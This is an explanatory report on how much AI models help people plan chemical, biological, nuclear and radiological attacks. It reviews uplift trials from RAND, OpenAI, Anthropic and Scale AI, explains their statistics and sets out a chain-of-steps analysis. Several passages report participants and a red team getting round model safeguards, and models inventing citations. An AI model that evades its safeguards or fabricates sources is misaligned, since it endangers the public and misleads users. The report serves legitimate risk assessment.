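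Poor strategic judgement does more damage over a long project. Mythos 5 tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. Its timelines were optimistic, and reviewers repeatedly made it revise them. It also failed to account for how errors build up over many steps. A beginner could follow a plan like this for months, do most of it correctly and still fail.

All of these failures are worse for a novice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed the former weapons scientists, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Her point is strongest when mistakes stay hidden. A gardener whose tomatoes wilt the next day knows something went wrong and can ask again, but a user whose mistake takes weeks to show, or looks like success, will probably build on it. Asking a second model may reveal a disagreement, but the novice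 still has to decide which model to believe, and it won't help if both learned the same error.

### How far the models of 2026 have changed this

In 2023 Casagrande thought that frequent errors might be what kept models from supporting a long scientific project, and that if trends continued, the 2024 models would no longer have this weakness. Models have improved since then, but more slowly than he expected. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 cited its sources more accurately than earlier models did. Joe Torres, who worked on Active Site's laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that newer models also seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. But two and a half years after Casagrande's statement, Mythos 5 still made up some citations and data.

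Anthropic expects that better prompting and software around Mythos 5 could reduce how often the model invents citations and loses track of requirements in long sessions. It makes no such prediction about the model's weak strategic judgement, which it lists among the main reasons Mythos 5 can't yet replace the world's leading weapons-relevant specialists.

Anthropic also found that the model gave more help to users with more expertise, and that its performance dropped quickly when users steered it badly. Both findings count against the idea that a model can tutor beginners well. The kinds of help a novice needs most, such as a warning about a bad plan, are still among the least reliable. Non-experts did gain from the model in Anthropic's paper exercises, but an expert can use its strengths while catching many of its mistakes.

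### When the model runs the software itself

An agent is a model connected to software tools, which it uses in a series of steps. It can search for a paper, write a program, run it, read the result and try again. With a chatbot, the user has to carry each answer over to the next step, but an agent does some of this work itself.

Outsiders find specialist tools like AlphaFold hard to use, and language models could make them much easier. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents within the next few years. The agents would run a set of specialist tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Users would then need to know much less about the tools, and might not need to know that they exist.

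Agents can already do parts of this. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions achieved on average 82% of the original tools' performance. It also did better than any other model on the steps of a protein-design project that it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. GPT-5.5 had shown strong biological reasoning in similar tests but sometimes made trivial errors, such as indenting a line of code incorrectly.

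An agent can often correct an error like that, because the program fails at once and produces an error message. A failed laboratory experiment gives no such message, and a person has to notice the failure and describe it to the model. Agents therefore improve most quickly on the parts of a task done on a computer. Even there, limited judgement remains a problem. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol was useful to experts on sensitive tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

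An agent may make bad advice harder for a novice to spot, because it may deliver a finished result that rests on a poor choice twenty steps earlier, whereas a person following a chatbot's instructions sees each step. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself or carried out unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous microbe. It warns that agents make planning, troubleshooting and coordination easier for people who already have such a project in mind.

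## Paper trials of AI against the internet

Researchers run paper trials to measure how much a model helps a person. In these trials, people write plans or answer questions but do no laboratory work. Two trials published in January 2024 found little or no difference between people with a chatbot and people with only the internet. They were the main evidence for the then-common claim that a model adds little to a web search. Trials of newer models have found much larger differences.

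### How a paper trial works

The organisers assign participants at random to one of two groups. The control group can use the internet without AI tools, and the other group can use the internet and a model. If participants could choose, the people who picked the model might be keener or better with computers, and nobody could tell whether the model or the people had caused any improvement. Random assignment tends to even out these differences between people, but only in large groups, because one brilliant participant can change the result in a group of five.

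Everyone then works on the same kind of task under the same time limit, and experts grade the answers with a rubric that lists what a good answer contains. Ideally the graders don't know who had the model, but they may be able to guess. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists.

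### RAND's red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked researchers to play attackers, which is known as red-teaming. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which the report calls A and B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

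Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the 12 plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biology score × operations score)

This lowers the score of a plan that is good in one respect and hopeless in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was 2.37 rather than the ordinary average of 2.88.

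The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan came close to being satisfactory. One team member said that model A "just saves time". Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

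Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and got the highest score of all 15 teams, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of academic papers rather than to the model. Only four graders scored its plan, which did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a model.

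### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial in which participants worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version.

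Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Claude for Anthropic, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. Most participants took 20 to 30 minutes per task. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later, more advanced steps.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and inconclusive, because none of the differences was statistically significant. It found no sign that GPT-4 saved time. It also suspected that part of the gain in completeness came from writing style, since a model writes down details that a person searching the web often leaves out.

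OpenAI based each task on a different organism and process so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. It also limited the number of participants, because each of them learned something about biological threats. Both precautions were sensible, but a small trial can miss a real effect, and unconnected tasks can't show whether a model helps people combine the separate steps, which is the help that Amodei considers dangerous.

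### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than 5% of the time. If it isn't significant, chance could explain it, but so could a real effect that the trial was too small to confirm. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effects the trial rules out. The scores Mouton and colleagues published give a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The average plan scored about 3.4, so a 0.8-point improvement would be considerable. The trial is good evidence that the models of 2023 didn't turn poor plans into good ones, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

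OpenAI's trial had 25 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. An effect of that size would lift the average participant above three-quarters of the control group. The trial would probably miss a much smaller effect.

OpenAI then made real effects even harder to detect by running a separate test for each measure, task and group. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, and if the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the smallest effect that a trial with 25 people per group can reliably detect rises to about 1.1 standard deviations.

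Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues in *When looked at carefully* that OpenAI didn't need the correction. He says the trial had one obvious question, whether people are more accurate with GPT-4, and one test would have answered it. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Marcus is right, because the correction protects against false alarms, and OpenAI itself writes that in this field a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

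Marcus overstates some of his other arguments. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI had chosen as a cause for concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus describes this as a fourfold increase, but it rests on only five people. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also points out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if the results were independent. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised its scores on every one.

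### How refusals can hide a model's ability

In the RAND study, model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. A trial like this measures what an attacker could have got from the public product at the time. It doesn't measure what the same model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, which matters more if the developer has published the model's weights.

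Refusals may have affected the RAND scores. The teams with model A complained most about its refusals on biology. They scored lower on biology than the team with only the internet in three of the four scenarios, but equalled or beat that team on operations in all four. This is what one would expect if the model was useful when it answered, although four teams are far too few to be sure.

Refusals also complicate the comparison between experts and students in OpenAI's trial. About 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to get past the safeguards. Marcus took the results to mean that models help experts and that non-experts are less of a worry. But the experts had more training and also used a model that refused less often, so we can't tell from the trial which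 explains their larger gain.

Using GPT-4 was also optional, and some people with access never used it, so the averages understate its effect on those who did. OpenAI defends this design as realistic, since a real attacker might also underrate the tool.

### Larger gains in 2025 and 2026

In its own trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants had a version of Claude without safeguards, while the control group had only basic internet resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

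In the trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the control group scored 25% and the group with the model scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points, according to *Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times, just below the limit of 2.8 times it had set for acceptable risk, and considered it close enough to that limit to call for caution.

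The gain of 38 percentage points is large compared with the margins, so Claude probably helped. The ratio is much less certain. If the margins describe the uncertainty in each average, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The trial was too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8, so Anthropic had good reason not to be reassured by a result just under its limit.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, had more participants and covered a wider range of tasks. Forty-seven people with backgrounds in science or engineering did programming and other long tasks, each with or without models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Participants with models could consult several at once, including OpenAI's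 o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those without models had to switch off the AI summaries in their search results.

The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Novices with models were right just over 17% of the time by the researchers' estimate, compared with about 5% for the control group, or about three and a half times as often. Applying the odds ratio to the control group's 5% gives a similar accuracy of about 18%, with a range of about 12% to 27% across the confidence interval.

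Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average, while novices without them scored 5%. On a similar test about human pathogens, models raised the novices' average from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts still outscored novices with models in molecular biology. The same ten people gave all the written answers, so these comparisons are less reliable than the number of questions suggests. Some participants had previously worked on testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

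Models didn't improve scores on one task, a long virology exercise in which the control group scored 58% and the group with models 53%. The researchers had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, and they think this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of a model's help on such a task comes from finding the right source. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

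The models made the novices more accurate, but the novices were still badly overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally sure members of the control group.

In nearly 90% of cases, participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Scale AI takes this as evidence that refusals did little to limit access. But it is weak evidence about openly dangerous requests, because the Virology Capabilities Test contains no overtly hazardous material.

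Anthropic has also run trials with experts, and reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 gave biologists with doctorates an uplift of 1.97 times on a virology task, compared with the internet alone. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two more trials with human participants, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives average scores on the virology task that range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. Another account of the card gives 0.37 for biologists with only the internet and 0.64 for biologists with a model. The accounts may describe different trials or groups, but both report much higher scores with a model.

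| Trial | Participants | Task | Difference with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 12 teams of three | Attack plan | −0.22 on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 students | Five separate tasks | +0.25 on a 10-point scale |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts | Five separate tasks | +0.88 on a 10-point scale |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Acquisition plan | +38 percentage points |
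| Scale AI, February 2026 | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | About +12 percentage points |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Written protocols | +0.27 or +0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The last column does not show a growth curve, because the scales and tasks are too different. Part of the jump between RAND's result and Anthropic's may also come from the removal of safeguards rather than from better models. The virology trial gives better evidence that the models themselves have improved, because it compared two models in the same trial. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors per protocol, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company.

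### Thin evidence and private rubrics

In December 2024 Peppin and colleagues found only four studies of how language models help people plan biological attacks. One had no internet-only group. In another, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or saying whether the result was significant. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four, so the evidence depended heavily on one firm's judgement. Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in April 2024, later graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial.

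The Scale AI study has since filled part of the gap in evidence that Peppin and colleagues complained about, with an internet-only group, a published method and a clear result. It doesn't cover the whole chain of steps from an idea to an attack, which is the research they mainly asked for. Matthew Walsh (2024) made a similar point about the RAND and OpenAI trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He thought even their modest conclusions might overstate the risk, because the trials tested access to information and not the making of a weapon.

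In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had published about their tests and found that outsiders often have to take the results on trust. Anthropic didn't publish the rubric for its Opus 4 trial or explain how it had chosen its limits. One limit was a fivefold uplift over the control group, which scored 25%. Reaching it would take a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't state in the system card whether a plan can score more than 100%.

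Developers have a good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed rubric for a weapons plan lists what an attacker has to get right. Ho and Berg accept this, but they point out that nobody could misuse the range of possible scores. Without such basic facts, other scientists can't judge whether 63% means a nearly workable plan or a well-written one that lacks important parts.

Ho and Berg also worry that developers have a reason to test gently or report little, because finding a dangerous ability may mean delaying a release or paying for stronger safeguards. Outside graders only partly solve this, because the company still chooses the task, the limit and which results to publish. Anthropic, however, reported a result that went against this incentive, since the trial contributed to its decision to adopt costlier safeguards. This makes it less likely that Anthropic played down the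 danger, but it doesn't make the measurement more precise.

A company may also have the opposite bias and exaggerate the danger to make its model look powerful. Independent trials are the best protection against both biases, but they are rare for any one model. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and credited Anthropic with one human uplift trial and the other six with none. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was 18 months old by then. Ho and Berg note that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable.

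More testing since then hasn't made the judgements easier. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 didn't reach its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, objects that the decision depends mostly on tests with human experts, that there may have been fewer than ten of them, and that only three assessed chemical weapons.

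Ho and Berg don't think the company tests provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still consider Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 largely justified, because the tests make the danger plausible and nobody can rule it out. These positions are compatible, since a company can reasonably take precautions against a danger it hasn't proved.

### Higher scores and fatal errors

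A rubric gives credit for each correct part of a plan, even though one wrong part may make the weapon fail. If all ten steps of a plan have to work, a plan with three correct steps scores 30% and one with nine scores 90%, but both fail. A trial can therefore find a large rise in scores without any rise in the number of plans that would work.

Participants with Claude Opus 4 made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group. But the Claude 4 models still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", according to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code*. A year later, the protocols written with Mythos Preview still averaged more than four critical errors, and the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

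The higher scores still matter, because a fall in the average number of critical errors can greatly increase the number of rare successes while the typical plan still fails. If critical errors occurred at random and independently, about 0.14% of plans would have none at an average of 6.6 errors per plan (e^−6.6), and about 1.4% would have none at an average of 4.3 (e^−4.3). Nearly every plan would fail in both cases, but ten times as many would be free of critical errors at the lower average. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

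An attacker could also correct some errors while trying out a plan, which participants in a paper trial never do. But trying it out would also reveal problems that no rubric covers. RAND's researchers expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning.

For this reason, a paper trial is more informative when people fail than when they succeed. A group that can't write a sound plan even with a model's help is unlikely to carry one out, but a group with a good plan may still fail in the lab. Ho and Berg make a similar point about question-and-answer tests, where a low score is reassuring but a high one is hard to interpret.

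### Which version of "little beyond a search" survives

The claim that a model adds little to a web search was a reasonable summary of the trials published in early 2024, as long as "little" could include a moderate effect, which those trials couldn't detect. The claim is no longer true of what people can write or work out on a computer. Novices and experts both do much better with recent models than with the internet alone, and the differences are too large to be explained by chance or by one company's grading.

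Still, none of these trials has shown a model enabling a novice to produce a plan that experts considered workable. This fits the distinction Amodei drew in 2024 between answering separate questions better than Google and giving help that a person can stitch together. Models have clearly done the first, and in paper trials they have moved closer to the second.

Even the narrower claim depends partly on how long the trials lasted. Anthropic's participants in 2025 had two days, and Scale AI's had at most 13 hours per task. The RAND teams had seven weeks, but they used models that are now three years old. A patient group with a current model might produce a much better plan than any in these trials.

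## Why the whole chain of steps matters more than any one answer

People who used recent models in the paper trials wrote much better plans, but the plans still contained errors that would have stopped a real attack. How much the improvement matters depends on how the parts of an attack rely on one another.

### Five stages that have to fit together

Policy writers usually divide a CBRN attack into planning, acquiring materials and equipment, producing the harmful substance, preparing it as a usable weapon, and delivering it to the target. Bajema and Zarka (2025) list almost the same stages in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They write that success requires "mastery of all stages, not just one", and that each stage needs a different mix of scientific, engineering and logistical skill.

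Each stage also has to produce something the next stage can use. Even if every answer attackers followed was correct, they may complete the production stage with a result they can't use in the next stage.

Suppose someone completes all five stages of a project correctly, but each of the four joins between stages has only an 80% chance of fitting. The whole project then works 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A model that takes the whole project into account might improve that figure, but one that only answers separate questions would not, even if every answer were perfect.

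### Multiplying the steps

If every step has to succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the separate chances:

P(whole chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working. The chance that all seven work is below 1%. The table varies her example. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

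| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|
| All seven at 50% | 0.8% |
| One at 95%, six at 50% | 1.5% |
| All seven at 80% | 21% |
| Six at 95%, one at 1% | 0.7% |

An excellent answer to one question might raise the chance of success at one step from 50% to 95%. This nearly doubles the chance of completing the chain, but the attacker still fails more than 98 times out of 100. A smaller improvement at all seven steps, from 50% to 80%, multiplies the chance of completing the chain by about 27 (1.6⁷). End-to-end assistance is more worrying than a few brilliant answers because modest gains multiply across the chain. A general-purpose model may help a little with every part of a task, whereas a good textbook usually covers only one.

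In the last row, the attacker is nearly certain to succeed at six steps and nearly certain to fail at the seventh, and does slightly worse overall than one with an even chance at every step. More help with the six easy steps adds almost nothing, because even certainty at all six would only bring the overall chance of success to 1%. Raising the difficult step from 1% to 50% would bring it to 37%.

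An average score would hide this difference. The attacker with one hopeless step averages 82% across the seven steps, slightly more than the attacker with 80% at every step, but the second attacker is about 29 times as likely to complete the chain. Evaluators who average a model's scores across steps could therefore rank two models in the wrong order. It would be more useful to report the weakest step separately and say whether a better model could help with it.

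### Steps that depend on one another

In practice, the steps aren't independent. A group with money, patience and trained members will probably do better at every step than a careless one. Suppose half of all groups have a 90% chance at each of the seven steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. But the capable groups complete the chain 48% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true average is about 24%, roughly 30 times higher.

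People who estimate each step separately can easily make this mistake. The estimate for the fifth step should be the chance of success for someone who has already completed the first four, and that person is probably more capable than the average beginner.

Attackers' reliance on other people or on AI can also work against them. Terrorists who wanted nuclear material would probably have to bribe insiders and pay brokers, and the Cato Institute points out that any of these people could betray them or supply something useless. Recruiting more people may solve one problem but make every later stage riskier. Similarly, if a group relies on a single model throughout, a mistake the model makes during planning may affect everything that follows.

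### Trying again or trying something easier

The figures so far are for a single attempt at the chain. If each attempt has a 21% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 69% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.79⁵). If each has a 0.8% chance, five attempts have only about a 4% chance.

An attacker who fails at one step may be able to retry it instead of starting over. If each of the seven steps has a 50% chance of success and the attacker can try each one twice, the chance of success at each step rises to 75% and the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.8% to 13%. With three tries per step, the chance of completing the chain reaches 39%. Retrying only works if the attacker notices a failure before moving on, so a model that helps someone recognise and diagnose failures could matter more than one that gives slightly better initial instructions.

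The same reasoning appears in older writing about nuclear terrorism. An article from NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, presents an argument by the investor Warren Buffett, whose companies insure against disasters. He argues that if the chance of a successful nuclear terrorist attack stays at 10% a year, an attack within 50 years is almost certain. The calculation is correct (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is 99.5%), but the result depends heavily on the assumed 10%. At 0.1% a year, the chance over 50 years is about 5%.

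Attempts, like steps, aren't independent. A 21% chance of success might mean that about a fifth of groups are capable of succeeding and the rest never will be, in which case trying again doesn't help. But a group that learns from its failures has a better chance each time.

Money, materials and the risk of detection also limit how often anyone can try. Olvera notes that testing takes time and creates its own risks, and that people running a secret laboratory can't call a technician when their equipment breaks. Suppose each failed attempt brings a 30% chance that the police find the group or its money runs out. The chance of success within five attempts then falls from 69% to about 45%, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 47%.

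Attackers who get stuck can also look for an easier route. The chain describes one way of carrying out one kind of attack, but the risk depends on the best route open to the attackers, so showing that one route is nearly impossible doesn't show that they all are. Often, though, the easiest route doesn't involve CBRN weapons at all. Bajema and Zarka note that conventional weapons are usually much easier to get, use and control, and the experts they interviewed thought most non-state actors stick to methods they know.

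### How much reassurance the chain offers

Olvera uses the chain to argue that AI doesn't bring biological weapons within reach of unskilled people. She accepts that language models help with research and planning, but most of the difficult steps are physical, so she expects the overall odds of success to "remain extremely low" even if a model improves the odds at some steps.

Sceptics about nuclear terrorism made the same kind of argument long before chatbots. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, concluded that an attack was extremely unlikely because terrorists would have to overcome a series of independent barriers. According to Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, Mueller used work by Michael Levi, who counted 20 steps, any of which could ruin the attempt. The chance of completing all 20 is about one in a million if each step has a 50% chance of success, but 12% if each has a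 90% chance. The length of the list therefore matters less than the probability the analyst assigns to each step, which usually nobody has measured.

*A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* treats the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance of nuclear terrorism as relatively insignificant for policy, because the consequences would be so terrible. That goes too far, since governments have to divide their money among many dangers and a twentyfold difference should affect how they do it. But a low probability doesn't settle the matter by itself. Seven steps with a 50% chance of success each give an overall chance of about 1%, while seven at 80% give about 20%, so a fairly ordinary disagreement about each step is enough to produce the disputed range.

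Olvera's argument is convincing for a novice who works alone, has little money and can't recover from many failures, but it is weaker for a patient group whose members already have some of the skills. Olvera herself makes an exception for people with very substantial resources and expects experts to do much better in their own fields. Her 50% figure is also an example, so the result of less than 1% isn't an estimate of the real risk. In her account, several physical steps remain difficult whatever help a model gives, and the public is protected only as long as that is true.

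Defenders can also greatly reduce an attacker's overall chance of success by making a single step much harder. If an attacker has an 80% chance at each of seven steps, the chance of completing all seven is 21%. If the authorities cut the chance at one step to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 0.3%. A reliable control on materials can therefore offset a lot of help from an AI model.

### When public facts add up to a secret

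American secrecy rules have long reflected the idea that pieces of information that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a presidential order that lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that deserves protection and isn't revealed by the separate items. NASA has the same rule in the *Compilation* section of its regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. The US Navy has told its classifiers to consider the rule because its networks hold a large volume of data. The Department of Energy seems to follow similar reasoning when it withholds the reading list from the Nth Country Experiment.

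Specialists disagree about whether the rule makes sense. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at the US nuclear site Oak Ridge, argued that officials should not classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the compiler has added nothing of substance. He reasoned that an adversary who can get the separate facts can put them together without help, and that if the result does reveal a secret, officials should have classified at least one of the facts in the first place.

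In a chain of steps, the value of each piece of information depends on the others, so the damage from releasing them doesn't add up item by item. Quist assumed that it does when he also argued that releasing any number of unclassified items does zero damage because releasing each one does zero damage. If a chain has seven steps, correct answers for six of them, or for the seventh alone, may be worth almost nothing to someone who lacks the rest, but all seven together are worth far more.

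Even Quist allows officials to classify some compilations if an expert has added something, such as a judgement about which sources are reliable. He also cites guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the fact that information is "complete for its intended purposes" may be classified. This comes close to the concern about end-to-end assistance, because a model that sorts good sources from bad ones and correctly tells the user that nothing is missing has added information that wasn't on any of the web pages.

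American courts have sometimes accepted the idea. A later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, published as a chapter, describes a 1982 case in which a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major US Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release them all, remarking that different people could have asked for them one at a time. The appeals court reversed the order and accepted the Army's argument that the full set was more sensitive than its parts.

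The chapter also mentions a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say how to classify a list of 23 or 499. AI developers have a similar problem with a long conversation in which every answer looks harmless, because there may be no single answer at which the help becomes end-to-end.

The precedent shows that "it's all public" has never been a complete defence, even for governments deciding what to publish, but it doesn't show that AI companies should treat public science as secret. US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, while a chatbot assembles material from all kinds of sources for anyone who asks. Secrecy rules also deal with what a compilation reveals, whereas an attacker with complete instructions for a weapon still has to carry them out.

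The biggest difference is the adversary. Quist tells classifiers to assume that whoever receives the information is highly qualified and knows all the related public material. That assumption is sensible for a foreign intelligence service, which can do its own compiling, so his objection to the rule is strong in that case. The objection is much weaker for a novice, who can't do the compiling well without help.

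### Which stage holds people back

An analyst estimating how much a model could change the risk from a particular weapon should ask which stage stops most people. That stage differs for each kind of weapon.

| Weapon | Main obstacle | How much a model could help with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Getting fissile material | Little directly, though it might help someone plan a theft |
| Radiological | Getting a strong radioactive source | Little |
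| Chemical | Getting controlled ingredients and producing enough | Some |
| Biological | Skilled work with living material | Possibly a lot, if the missing skill can be put into words |

#### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Cato Institute considers the industrial effort of making it beyond any stateless group now and for the foreseeable future, so terrorists would have to steal or buy it. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI can't produce it either.

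The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) supports this view. It draws on workshops with nuclear security experts and concludes that the main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than dangerous knowledge. The Forum is an industry body set up by AI developers, so its members benefit from a finding that directs attention away from their models, but outside nuclear specialists had reached the same conclusion long before. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on a meeting about AI and nuclear weapons, notes that governments developed nuclear technology and kept tight control of it, whereas private companies do most AI research. Governments therefore already control the main barrier to a nuclear weapon, whatever AI companies do.

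A model might still help someone get past that barrier. The Forum's experts worried most about the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) divides the chain of steps for each crime into choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying out the attack. Facilities' security depends partly on outsiders not knowing how it works. But civilian nuclear operators have traditionally published a good deal about safety and operations, which was less risky when people had to request documents and read them by hand. The Forum warns that a model could quickly combine scattered public information of this kind and draw new inferences from it, the same compilation problem that arises with weapon designs.

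The Forum suggests that strengthening security at facilities may make more sense than focusing on what models can do. AI companies would struggle to test for this danger anyway, because the information needed for a realistic test is often classified. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), written after a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California, describes the same division of knowledge. AI companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but weapons experts are needed to judge whether it creates a real danger. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents the meeting's principles, which include safeguards against AI-assisted attacks on facilities for theft or sabotage.

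#### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon doesn't need fissile material, so its chain is shorter. Radioactive sources are far more common than weapons-grade uranium because hospitals and factories use them, but governments license the stronger ones and anyone who mishandles one may be badly injured. Access matters more than knowledge, so a model can add relatively little. The harm would also normally be much smaller than that of a nuclear explosion, and much of it would likely be contamination, cleanup costs and public fear. Bajema and Zarka don't cover radiological weapons, and specialists have written much less about AI's effect on them than about its effect on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

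#### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons depend on precursors, the ingredients used to make the toxic substance. Governments control many of them, and Bajema and Zarka report that large quantities remain hard to get. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so an attacker generally needs more of it to harm more people. Larger amounts are more dangerous to handle and more likely to attract attention.

AI can help more here than in the nuclear case, because chemistry is a large commercial field with plenty of public data. The experts Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI could help with research and some of the planning, but they thought weaponisation would still require skilled chemists and suitable facilities. They also saw little reason for attackers to look for new methods when old ones work. Aum Shinrikyo completed this chain of steps without AI, but it had resources that most would-be attackers lack.

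Between 17 and 34 people answered each of the survey's questions on chemical weapons, and the study appeared in September 2025. It is therefore better evidence of what informed specialists believed then than of what models can do now. It still helps identify the obstacles, because access to controlled materials changes much more slowly than AI.

### Why biology draws most concern

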